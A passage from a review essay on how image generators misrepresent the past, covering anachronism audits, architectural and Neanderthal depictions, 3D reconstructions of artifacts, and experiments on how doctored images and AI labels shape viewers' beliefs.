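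Pₘ(s | t) is the share of model m's images for period t that the classifier assigns to style s. SDXL rendered 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes as engravings, so its score is 0.93. SD3 rendered 86% of its scenes from that century as paintings, and FLUX.1 rendered 88% as paintings.

Users cannot easily turn these defaults off. When the researchers asked SDXL for photorealistic images and told it to avoid black and white, 83% of its seventeenth-century scenes still came out as engravings. Its 1910s scenes had mostly been monochrome photographs, and under these instructions most became paintings rather than colour photographs. The researchers don't count a default style as a factual error, though a viewer could mistake a generated engraving for a print from the period.

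The team looked for anachronisms in two steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read each prompt and predicted which modern things might wrongly appear, about nine per prompt. It also wrote a yes/no question for each, such as whether the person listening to music was using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can interpret images then answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer counted. The researchers calculated two figures for each type of object:

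Frequency = images containing the object / all the model's images for the period

Severity = images containing the object / cases in which GPT-4o predicted it

SD3's ironing scenes from the seventeenth century show how these work. One prompt produced ten images, and all ten contained modern ironing equipment, so the severity is 10/10, or 1. Ten images out of the model's 1,000 for that century give a frequency of 1%. (The paper's table lists 0.25%, apparently because it divides by the 4,000 images for all four centuries before the present one.)

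Modern clothing was the most frequent anachronism overall, but for SD3 in the same century its severity was only 0.03. Judging from the figures, GPT-4o predicted modern clothing for nearly every prompt, but few of the images showed it. Severity therefore measures how reliably a model makes a predicted mistake rather than how bad the mistake is.

About 15% of SD3's images of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries contained at least one anachronism, as did 20% of its images of the nineteenth century and 25% of its images of the 1930s. FLUX.1's rate was 12–13% for each century, and SDXL's was below 5%. The anachronisms included headphones in the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

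The wording of the prompts probably contributed. Two of them involve using "a device" to communicate or navigate, and in modern captions a device is nearly always electronic. Most of SDXL's early scenes were engravings, which contain fewer details to get wrong and may be harder for software to analyze, so its low rate does not necessarily mean it has learned more about the seventeenth century.

### Checking the automatic judges

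The researchers compared their method with human judgement on 1,800 of SD3's images, 200 from each of the nine periods before the present century. Three people recruited online checked each image for anachronisms. Excluding unreliable participants left 2,040 of the 5,400 answers. The remaining judges agreed fairly well (0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges). The method matched their majority view 75% of the time.

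That level of agreement is by itself weak evidence that the software catches most anachronisms. If the judges found anachronisms in a fifth of the images, a program that never reported one would match them 80% of the time. The judges were also members of the public, who would notice a smartphone but probably not a collar from fifty years too late, an error that would matter to a historian of dress.

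*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) also gives reason to doubt automatic judges. It tested five open models on dated subjects, such as a map of Europe in 1938 or the Berlin Wall on a particular day in 1983. Two trained people judged a sample of 500 images. No model got more than 75% right in any category, and the success rate for historical maps was as low as 15%. There is a right answer for where a border lay on a given date, so the judges could score the maps against real ones. None of the automatic judging methods tested scored above 72% on macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect images.

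Newer software still has trouble detecting anachronisms. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests image-interpreting models on historical photographs altered to include objects from the wrong period. The models recognised objects about as well in the altered photographs as in the originals. But the models, particularly the open-source ones, did much worse when they had to relate an object to the historical setting. A model may identify a wristwatch, for example, but fail to conclude that it doesn't belong in the scene. A generator that checks its output with such a model would let some anachronisms through.

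### What architectural historians found

*Architecture inside the mirage* tested five commercial platforms in January 2025, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Google's Imagen 3. The team requested four images of each of 30 architectural styles and features, and two architectural historians judged 42% of the images accurate. Accuracy ranged from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Imagen 3, but the differences between platforms were not statistically significant.

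This result is far worse than SD3's anachronism rate would suggest, largely because the historians' test is stricter. An image passes the HistVis check if the software finds nothing modern in it, whereas the historians required correct proportions, ornament and structure. An image of a church with no modern objects could therefore pass the HistVis check but fail the historians' test because its arches are wrong.

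Styles that the team classed as common averaged about two accurate images out of four, and rare ones averaged fewer than one. The capitals of classical columns were an exception to this pattern. The historians accepted 95% of the Corinthian capitals, which have elaborate carved leaves, but only 5% of the Doric and Ionic ones, which are plainer and just as famous. The generators often added Corinthian leaves to Doric capitals. Missing evidence can't explain these errors, because many Doric capitals survive and textbooks describe them. The generators tended to over-decorate, which happened to suit the Corinthian capital.

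The generators also confused medieval styles with their nineteenth-century revivals. A museum that wanted a Norman church might get a Victorian version of one, and a curator without architectural training could miss the error.

### Neanderthals and the age of the sources

A generator can also show a view of the past that specialists gave up decades ago, even while avoiding obvious anachronisms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) tested this with Neanderthals. Early researchers pictured Neanderthals as hunched and brutish, but archaeologists now credit them with varied and sophisticated behaviour.

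Magnani and Clindaniel asked DALL-E 3 for an "image depicting a day in the life of a neandertal, digital art". In a second version they added "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". DALL-E 3 normally rewrites a short prompt into a longer one before it draws, so they ran both versions with and without the rewriting and made 100 images each time. They also had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 200 paragraphs on the same subject, and for half of them they told it that it was an expert.

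For comparison they collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works that mention Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. They converted the abstracts, images and paragraphs into lists of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP gives similar lists to pictures and texts about similar things. The cosine distance between two lists a and b is:

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

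The distance between two lists of numbers is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each year, the study averaged the distance between the generated material and that year's abstracts. It then estimated the "age" of the content by averaging the dates of the closest quarter of the years, 20 in all. The estimate was near the early 1960s for ChatGPT's text, the late 1980s and early 1990s for DALL-E 3's images, and the early 1970s for the prompts that DALL-E 3 rewrote for itself.

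The expert wording helped a little. ChatGPT's expert paragraphs mentioned gathering plants, building open-air shelters and raising children, while the ordinary ones concentrated on caves and hunting. The share of paragraphs that fell outside every topic cluster the researchers found in the scholarly abstracts was 82% without the expert wording and 51% with it. The expert images with rewritten prompts had less body hair and more plausible faces.

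The researchers also examined the most typical image from each group. Most showed stooped figures covered in hair, with brows and jaws too extreme for any known Neanderthal. Muscular men dominated all the images, and a child appeared only in an expert version. The technology was too advanced, with thatched roofs, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools that nobody would make for tens of thousands of years.

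### What the estimated dates can show

These observations are stronger evidence of error than the estimated dates. If 20 years are a quarter of the total, about 80 years had abstracts. Material that resembled only the most recent work would score about 2013, the average of 2004 to 2023. Material that was no closer to one year than another would match 20 more or less random years and score near the middle of the range, between about 1973 and 1984. The images' scores are only a few years later than that, so the images may have no clear date rather than reflect the scholarship of the 1980s. The text's score of the early 1960s is harder to explain this way.

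The distance also depends on subject and phrasing. A paragraph about breakfast in a cave will be far from an abstract about ancient genomes even if every detail is right. A picture with accurate anatomy could be close to an old abstract because both concern hunting. The researchers thought the bodies in the images resembled drawings from the early twentieth century, much earlier than the date the calculation gave. The method can flag a possible mismatch between generated material and current research, but someone who knows the subject still has to look at the pictures.

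Magnani and Clindaniel suggest that copyright and paywalls may explain the dated content. They could download the full text of only 378 of the works they found, mostly works from 1927 or earlier whose American copyright had expired. Full texts became more common again in the early 2000s with open-access publishing. If developers faced the same restrictions when they collected training data, the models would have been trained on plenty of old research and relatively little of the later research that overturned it.

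The paywall explanation is plausible but untested, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. It also doesn't obviously explain a match with the 1960s, since most papers from that decade are still under copyright. The average could fall there if the closest years were split between the 1920s and the 2000s. Popular illustrations are another possible cause, since a generator learns what Neanderthals look like from pictures, and artists have been drawing hairy cavemen for more than a century. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing subjects whose recent literature is mostly free with subjects whose recent literature is mostly paywalled.

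### Accuracy and representation

Image generators tend to show some groups too often and others too rarely, as in the Neanderthal scenes with hardly any women or children. *Synthetic History* also tried to measure this, using face-analysis software to estimate the gender and race of people in the HistVis images and comparing the results with GPT-4o's estimates of what was plausible for each activity and period. For instance, if GPT-4o estimated that 20% of the people cooking were men and a model drew 70%, men would be overrepresented by 50 percentage points. By this standard, FLUX.1 drew too many men, even in cooking scenes. The models generally drew too many White people as well, though by less in scenes set closer to the present.

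GPT-4o's estimates are a weak benchmark for auditing image generators. The researchers checked them against historical statistics on education, farming and work, and they were off by an average of 4.6 points. The statistics didn't cover race, so the researchers tested estimates by continent instead and never checked the racial estimates directly. GPT-4o may also share popular assumptions about the past with the image generators, because both learned from similar material. The researchers describe the estimates as a coarse baseline and no substitute for historical records.

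The standard is also odd. The researchers told GPT-4o to think globally and not to focus on one region, but the people in any one eighteenth-century kitchen were not representative of the world's population. A model that set all ten of its cooking scenes in China could depict each one accurately and still greatly overrepresent East Asian people.

The same problem appeared in Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024, when users found that requests for historical figures could produce racially diverse groups of Nazi soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised to improve their accuracy before restoring the feature, which it began to do that August. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning was meant to correct image generators' tendency to show White men.

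Critics objected that pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers falsified history, and they were clearly right. Racial exclusion was central to Nazism, and the pictures hide that. People concerned about representation pointed out that models without a diversity correction are also inaccurate. If a model showed only men in an eighteenth-century kitchen before the correction, removing it brings that error back.

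Much of the dispute comes from treating all prompts alike. A prompt for "a doctor", with no date or place, involves no historical facts to get wrong, so showing a range of people is reasonable. For a German soldier in 1943, the evidence largely settles how he should look. Many requests fall between these. An inscription records a unit of Moors, soldiers from North Africa, at Burgh-by-Sands on Hadrian's Wall in the third century, so a North African face could be accurate in a picture of Roman Britain. Nobody knows how many North Africans walked down the street described in the earlier sections, so any mixture in the crowd is conjecture, including one where everyone is pale.

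*Synthetic History* cites 2025 research suggesting that people accept diversity in generated images more readily when the context is transparent and authentic. A caption could therefore explain that the maker chose a mixture of faces known from elsewhere in the province. The maker also needs to know how the software changed the request. DALL-E 3 added mammoths, tundra and heavy brow ridges when it rewrote the Neanderthal prompt, so a film-maker's cue sheet or a museum's paradata should include the rewritten prompt, where the software provides it, as well as the user's own.

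### Generators that start from a photograph

Generators can introduce errors even when they start from a real historical picture. *Towards Archival Engagement With AI* used 33 photographs from an Arizona Historical Society exhibition about Tucson to test three commercial tools that turn pictures into immersive scenes or video. Skybox often produced historically inaccurate results when people and markers of their identity were involved. LTX Studio was more consistent visually but subtly distorted how it represented them. DeeVid produced stable results but changed little.

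The study is small and covers one city, so it can't supply a general error rate. It also scores engagement alongside fidelity, which an archive should score separately, because a lively scene can earn marks for details the tool invented. Still, the results suggest a trade-off that an archivist should consider before choosing a tool, since the one that made the least change also had the fewest reported distortions.

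Newer generators also invent detail when they repair old pictures. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) tested a recent Google model on damaged and blurred images, including old film. The results were sharp and attractive, with recognisable faces and legible text, but on closer inspection the researchers found invented textures, shifted colours and backgrounds that no longer matched the original. Such errors are therefore not limited to the early model that dropped a brooch from a family portrait in 2025.

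Museum objects allow a more exact test, because conservators can measure them. In *Evaluating Generative AI for Museum Artifacts Documentation*, Farella, Rigon and colleagues (2026) gave three systems one photograph of each of eight objects and asked for a 3D model of each. The objects included a pot, two bronze statuettes, a wooden helmet, a glass vessel and a prehistoric saw made of wood and flint. The team compared the results with precise models built from many photographs.

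All three systems, SAM3D, Tripo3D and Trellis2, failed completely on the saw. They did best on the small bronzes. Trellis2's model of one statuette, 65 millimetres on its longest side, was off by at most about 5 millimetres. Only Tripo3D reproduced the pot's decoration correctly.

The average errors can mislead because they are averages of signed distances, which are positive where the generated surface lies on one side of the real one and negative on the other, so large errors can cancel. SAM3D's pot had an average error of only 0.8 millimetres, but parts of its surface were as much as 49 millimetres from the real one, on a pot about 315 millimetres high. Comparisons of such tools should include the spread and the largest error as well as the mean.

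Farella and colleagues conclude that these systems are promising for quick, approximate models but not accurate enough to document heritage. A single photograph also can't show the back of an object, so whatever the system puts there is conjecture, even if the object is in a museum case that anyone could walk round. Taking more photographs would help, but that is impossible when the object survives only in one old picture.

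### How much expert guidance helps

The audits so far mostly used short prompts and accepted whatever images came back. Arzomand and colleagues tested how much careful guidance could improve the results. They applied their HARF procedure to the larger of the two Bamiyan Buddhas, which is documented in photographs, measured drawings from the 1970s and later laser scans.

They wrote prompts in three layers. One gave the dimensions of the statue and its niche, another described the style, materials and weathering, and the last set the lighting and excluded modern elements. Before generating any images, they scored each prompt for completeness and kept only those with at least 24 points out of 30. They used fifteen versions of the prompt to make more than 200 images with OpenAI's Sora and two Google services. Software compared each image's proportions with the measurements, and specialists then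 reviewed the images that passed, rejecting several that the software had rated highly.

A panel of 33 specialists from various fields commented on the images and prompts. The team revised both, and then five experts with direct experience of Bamiyan scored eighteen final images. A score of at least 0.85 out of 1 meant that an image was exemplary, and a score from 0.75 to 0.84 meant that it needed minor revision. No image was exemplary, and the strongest needed minor revision.

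The guidance helped most where the team had firm measurements. For example, the separation between the head and the bun of hair on top improved by 0.13 on the scale, and experts trusted images with the right niche and proportions. Drapery, hair and parts of the face remained inconsistent. The generators tended to make the robe's folds too symmetrical and give the stone a cinematic finish, tendencies the researchers link to mostly Western training pictures.

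The result is encouraging because it shows that evidence in the prompt can improve the picture. But the test was limited to one statue, five final judges and models that have since been replaced. The completeness score measures the prompt, so a prompt can score well even when the historical record is poor. The Buddha's face had worn away long before 2001, so the team recorded it as undetermined, but the generators drew one.

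### Which faults better models are likely to remove

A newer model is not necessarily more accurate. SD3 came after SDXL, yet in HistVis it produced anachronisms at least three times as often in images of the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of HistVis on the leading generators of 2026, so their rate of anachronisms is unknown. They probably make fewer obvious mistakes, because they follow instructions more closely and some can search for information before generating an image. Some of the faults that the audits found come from the models, and others come from the historical record itself.

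| Fault | Example | Likely cause | Will better models remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray modern objects | Headphones in the eighteenth century | Words in the prompt evoke modern things | Mostly |
| Wrong form of a well-known feature | Leaves on a Doric capital | Habit of over-decorating | Probably, and sooner for common styles than rare ones |
| Invented detail in a restored photograph | Textures absent from the original | The model fills in what damage removed | Partly; lost detail stays lost |
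| Dated scholarship | Stooped, hairy Neanderthals | Old images and limited access to new research | Only if the sources improve too |
| Skewed selection of people and objects | Few women or children | What past artists drew and collectors kept | Partly, with deliberate correction |
| No evidence | The face of the Bamiyan Buddha | Nobody knows | No |

Better tests may speed up progress on anachronistic objects, because developers tend to improve what they measure. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general benchmark for image generators, includes a question on whether an image reflects the "iconic elements of a specific historical period". That wording could reward images of Vikings in winged helmets, which are iconic but historically inaccurate.

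Newer models still produce stereotypes about people. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested six generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, on social situations without a historical setting. The researchers labelled 2,400 images by hand and found bias more often in storyboards and comics than in single photographs. The same rates may not apply to historical scenes, but museums and film-makers who generate a sequence of pictures should check the whole sequence for which people appear in which roles.

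A generator that searches the web could find newer research on Neanderthals if it is free to read. Otherwise it may find only an abstract, or a popular article illustrated with a stereotypical hairy caveman. Publishers contribute to this problem as much as AI developers do.

The historical record is also selective, and a bigger training set doesn't fix that. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that museum and archive collections are not representative of what people made, because institutions chose what to collect and digitise. A model trained on every Roman object in every museum would learn far more about marble portraits than about wooden shutters.

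An audit that counts only errors will miss how much of an image is guesswork. Suppose an auditor lists 40 details in a generated Roman street and finds that evidence supports 12, contradicts 3 and leaves 25 open. The error rate is 7.5%. If a better model replaces the three errors with plausible guesses, the error rate falls to zero, but the share of conjecture rises from about 63% to 70%. Auditors could report both figures, along with the exact model and date, because viewers who see fewer mistakes would have less reason to suspect that most of the picture is guesswork.

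## Experiments and surveys on viewers

An error or a guess in a picture matters more if viewers believe it. Psychologists have used doctored photographs of real historical events to test whether they do, and several teams have since tested whether labels on AI images change what people believe. The label experiments mostly used news and political posts, so their results apply to pictures of the past only by analogy.

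### What a false picture does to beliefs about an event

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, altered photographs of two protests. They added a large crowd on both sides of the well-known picture of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. They also added police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful 2003 march in Rome against the war in Iraq.

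The teaching summary *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history* describes the main experiment, in which 187 students at two Italian universities saw either the original or the doctored version of each photograph, then answered questions from memory. Of those who saw the original Rome picture, 34% said people had been injured, compared with 67% of those who saw the doctored one. With 91 and 96 students in the two groups, the true gap could plausibly be from 20 to 47 percentage points, which is large even at the low end. But a third of the students who saw the original recalled injuries, so many of them were probably guessing.

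The doctored Beijing picture raised the students' estimates of how many people took part, but it did not make them rate the event as more violent. Their beliefs changed only about what the picture showed. Most of these students had been small children in 1989, so they knew of the event second-hand. In another experiment, 112 people aged 50 to 84 looked at the same photographs, and those who saw the doctored Rome picture said they were less likely to join a similar demonstration.

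Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* describes a later study in which Frenda and colleagues invented whole events. One picture showed President Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the false events, especially the ones that suited their politics.

Generative tools make such edits easy, and can also turn a photograph into a video. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs of daily life, news and documentary subjects. Everyone then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set, which differed between four groups. For two of the groups, AI had edited half of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a runner's ethnicity. The researchers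 then asked everyone about the original photographs. The table gives the share of wrong answers about the twelve pictures that had an edited version.

| Second set of pictures | Wrong answers | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs again | 18.9% | 1 |
| AI videos made from the original photographs | 23.7% | 1.25 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 1.67 |
| AI videos made from the edited photographs | 38.7% | 2.05 |

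The four documentary and archive photographs followed the same trend as the rest. People who saw videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than those who saw the same photographs again (4.5). Animating an unaltered photograph had no statistically significant effect. This is somewhat reassuring for film-makers who animate archive stills, but the questions covered details in the picture, not whether anyone had filmed the event.

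Confusion between the two sets may explain part of the effect. Someone who remembers a military vehicle, but not which set it was in, will give a wrong answer without having formed any belief about the real scene. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of labels, because every group saw the notice "AI-enhanced image". "Enhanced" suggests a sharper picture rather than one with different contents.

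These experiments altered scenes that people had already seen or heard about. Nobody remembers a street in Roman Britain, so viewers have no memory that a generated picture could distort, but also none that could contradict it. The picture may be the first detailed image of the place that a child sees. The teaching summary raises the same question of how misleading material affects people who are first learning about an event. It is reasonable to expect the effect to be at least as strong in such cases, but these studies did not measure it.

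### Telling generated pictures from real ones

Viewers who recognise a picture as generated can at least discount it, but how often they recognise one varies greatly with the choice of images. In the 2025 paper *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão asked 165 people to sort pictures into real and generated, 20 at a time, from a set of 120 difficult cases. They were right 54% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise a picture, and half of those guesses were right, they recognised only about 8% of the pictures. The line-up calculation for rebuilt faces treats guesses the same way.

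*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports much better results, with participants correctly identifying 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs. Accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99% before the researchers excluded some images based on accuracy. Some of the images that were easy to identify had obvious flaws that the researchers had not managed to remove. Average scores therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the images, and newer generators leave fewer flaws.

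People also misjudge how well they can spot AI material. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, reviews earlier work that found a pronounced gap between people's perceived and actual ability. Generated faces may be especially hard to spot. According to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), earlier experiments found that people judged some generated faces to be human more often than real ones.

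None of these tests used historical photographs, and it isn't obvious whether viewers would be better or worse at spotting generated pictures of the past. Old photographs are often grainy, blurred and colourless, which hides the odd skin and lighting that reveal a generated picture. But viewers who know the period have extra clues, such as a uniform that the army had not yet introduced. A test with old photographs would need to include viewers with and without this knowledge and report their results separately, because a single average could hide a large gap between them.

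Even 75% accuracy would give an archive little protection against generated photographs. Suppose its followers see 1,000 old photographs, of which 100 are generated, and they do as well as the participants who correctly identified 76% of generated photographs and 74% of real ones. They would catch 76 of the fakes but also reject 234 of the 900 real photographs. About three quarters of the photographs they called fake would be real.

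### Labels about process and labels about harm

Since viewers cannot reliably spot generated pictures, platforms and lawmakers have turned to labels. A process label describes how the content was made, for example "generated using artificial intelligence". A harm label warns that the content could mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers had identified as misleading, with one of several labels or none. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or respond to it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how strongly they believed its claim.

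In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. An effect of 0.14 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and one of 0.34 to about the 37th. These changes are modest, given that every image was misleading.

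Labeling the post "AI-generated" made almost no difference to whether people said they would share it, with changes of 0.04 and 0.07 that were not statistically significant. People may well share a picture they doubt because it is funny or beautiful, and many pictures of the past are both. Participants also only said whether they would share the post, and nobody actually posted anything.

Participants rated the "AI-generated" label highest for explaining how the image was made. On average, they also said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the label gives no information about that.

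Neither kind of label fits a careful reconstruction well. A harm label would be unfair for an archaeologist's picture that agrees with every find, and a process label would not distinguish that picture from one made with a one-line prompt, as in the Roman street example. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test an uncertainty label.

A few studies have looked at more detailed labels. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants saw AI images with basic, moderate or detailed labels. They found the more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and were no less inclined to engage with the images. This is encouraging for a museum that wants to write "road and footings excavated, everything else generated", though people may like a label without understanding it.

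The reason a publisher gives for using AI also affects how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media feeds, describes an experiment by Li and Lu on generated news images. Readers responded better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost, but they still trusted the publisher less than they would have with a photograph. A museum might likewise do better to explain that "no picture of this street survives" than to give no reason, but this is a guess based on a study of news readers. *Unspectacular Feed* also notes that researchers know less about how to link a disclosure to the specific parts of an image that AI altered, which is what a partly generated reconstruction needs.

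### True claims with labels and false claims without them

Because every image in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, the experiments couldn't show what a label does to a truthful post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a survey of 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union. Participants judged whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts paired true and false claims with AI and human-made images, in all four combinations. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that didn't, and gives a historical example of each type of post.

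| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people rejected the claim | An invented photograph of a battle that never took place |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed the claim | A correct caption on Roman shops beside a generated street |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer people rejected the claim | A real photograph with the wrong date |
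| True claim, human-made image | No clear change | A real photograph with the right date |

Participants apparently used the label as a shortcut, taking "AI-generated" to mean that a claim was false and the lack of a label to mean that it was true. The label helped only slightly with false claims that had AI images, which participants judged correctly 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not.

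The researchers also measured how well people could separate true claims from false ones, using a score called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero, and someone who believes 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones scores 0.48. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people very slightly worse at telling truth from falsehood, though the difference is only just statistically significant. The labels more clearly changed which posts people believed.

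*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on political news posts, with a total of 11,044 people. Labels on AI images reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some of the images had labels, people saw the unlabelled ones as more authentic.

That last result resembles the implied truth effect, which researchers first described for fact-checkers' warnings. If some items carry a warning, people assume the rest have passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend educating users about what AI labels mean, but this finding suggests an explanation alone may not be enough.

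The effect does not always appear. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines without pictures and found no increase in belief in the unlabelled ones, but labels lowered belief in true headlines because people assumed that AI had written the whole story. If a museum caption says only "AI-generated", visitors may likewise assume that AI chose the position of the road, when an archaeologist measured it.

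*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical profiles of Airbnb hosts, supposedly written by AI or by the host. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and host-written profiles. By analogy, a gallery that shows only generated pictures, with a sign at the door explaining this, might lose less trust than one that shows a few labelled generated pictures among real photographs. The profiles were text and the readers were choosing a place to stay, so a museum should test the idea before relying on it.

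AI labels don't identify real photographs with false captions. If a historical picture account posts a real photograph from 1932 as a scene from 1917, no AI label will appear, and in a feed full of labels readers may trust the caption more than they otherwise would. An archive can give dates and sources for its real photographs as well as label the generated ones, so that readers have more to judge by than a missing label.

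### Whether a warning cancels the picture

Wittenberg and colleagues compared people who saw a labeled picture with people who saw the same picture unlabeled. Every group saw a misleading picture, so they could not measure how much of the picture's influence the label removed. Nash's experiments allow that measurement and used real events of the recent past, but an artist had edited the photographs by hand.

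In the first experiment, 203 British adults looked at a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. One group saw the genuine picture. The other two groups saw a version in which an artist had added protesters' placards and riot police and given the runner a worried face. One of these two groups also saw a prominent box reading "Note: This image has been Photoshopped". Everyone then estimated how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest.

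The other two experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used a photograph of Prince William and Kate Middleton's 2011 wedding procession. Instead of a notice, some people saw a deliberately crude fake with objects of the wrong size and a police motorcycle without a front wheel. The table gives the median estimate of protesters per thousand.

| Photograph | Torch relay | Royal wedding | Royal wedding, repeated |
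|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Convincing fake | 35 | 11 | 20 |
| Fake with a notice, or crude fake | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In all three experiments, people who saw an admitted or obvious fake gave significantly higher estimates than those who saw the genuine photograph. This includes the last column, where the medians are equal but the answers as a whole were higher. Across the three experiments, convincing fakes raised the estimates by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious fakes by 0.50. Nash concluded that the doctored photographs were not reliably less powerful when people could tell they were fake.

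This is true of the statistical tests, but it is easy to read too much into them. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

With about 65 people in a group, as in the torch relay experiment, a researcher has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations but will often miss one of 0.2. Even the combined groups of about 200 give a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.28 or more. The gap between convincing and obvious fakes was 0.20, with a margin of error from zero to 0.40. The warnings may therefore have removed a quarter or more of the picture's effect, or almost none. The data show fairly firmly that most of the effect survived.

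Nash suggests that a picture of protesters may make the idea of protest feel familiar, and that people mistake this feeling for knowledge. The picture may also remind people of real protests they have seen elsewhere, which then blend with their memory of the event. In both cases, someone can know that a picture is fake and still come away with a changed impression. The effect was narrower than in the Italian study by Sacchi and colleagues. Only eight of Nash's 28 comparisons were statistically significant, against 16 of 27 in the Italian study. The clearest effect was on answers about the number of protesters, which the picture showed directly.

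Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for text in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They tested messages about public policy with 1,601 Americans, and labeling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This seems reasonable for an argument, since a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it. It is harder to justify being persuaded by a labeled picture of the past, because it contains no argument that a viewer can check.

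Some viewers don't notice labels. Nash showed 32 volunteers the torch relay picture with its prominent notice, and five could not afterwards give the gist of the notice. Some of Wittenberg's participants admitted that they had at first missed the small banner below the image, and many of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Lockhart and Tessono (2025) concluded in *Human or AI?*, a Canadian assessment of labels on social media, that the platforms' current approach isn't working. Viewers probably give labels less attention on a real feed than in a survey where they are paid to look.

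Museums have reason to be careful about what they put in a picture, because a caption will not fully undo its effect. If no evidence suggests that soldiers patrolled a Roman street, adding a few for atmosphere could give visitors the idea that the town was under occupation, even if a panel beside the picture labels them as conjecture.

### Whether viewers understand displays of uncertainty

Specialists relied mostly on experience and reasoning to choose among false colour, transparency and the other displays described earlier. The most closely related experimental evidence comes from research on charts.

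*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of how to show two kinds of uncertainty in the same chart, draws on MacEachren and colleagues' earlier ratings of how intuitively visual effects suggest uncertainty. Blur was rated highest, transparency moderate and colour hue low. People also agreed that more blur or transparency means less certainty, whereas no hue naturally means "uncertain". This fits the clash between archaeologists' colour scales, and it means viewers of a coloured reconstruction have to read the legend.

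The ranking may not hold for photorealistic pictures. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus or moving, so if a museum blurred the conjectural upper storeys of the Roman shops, visitors might just assume that the camera had focused on the road. Transparency should lose less of its effect, because solid buildings are never transparent in photographs. Visitors could easily mistake a soft red tint for paint, particularly in a town where archaeologists have found red plaster, though nobody will mistake a bright green wall for a real one.

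Photographic realism could raise belief by itself. Nash cites experiments by Newman and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept a trivia claim when a related photograph appeared beside it, even though the photograph was not evidence for the claim. One of their papers has "photographs (or words)" in its title, so the effect may not be limited to photographs. To isolate the effect of photographic realism, researchers would have to show people the same street, with the same details, as a photograph, a watercolour and a plain model, and ask which parts they believed.

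The sensitivity score d′ from the label experiments would suit such a test. Visitors could look at a reconstruction and say, for each of twenty parts, whether archaeologists had found evidence for it. H would be the share of evidenced parts, such as the road, that they marked as evidenced, and F the share of invented parts, such as the shutters, that they marked as evidenced. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how the score behaves.

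| What visitors see | Evidenced parts they accept | Invented parts they accept | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
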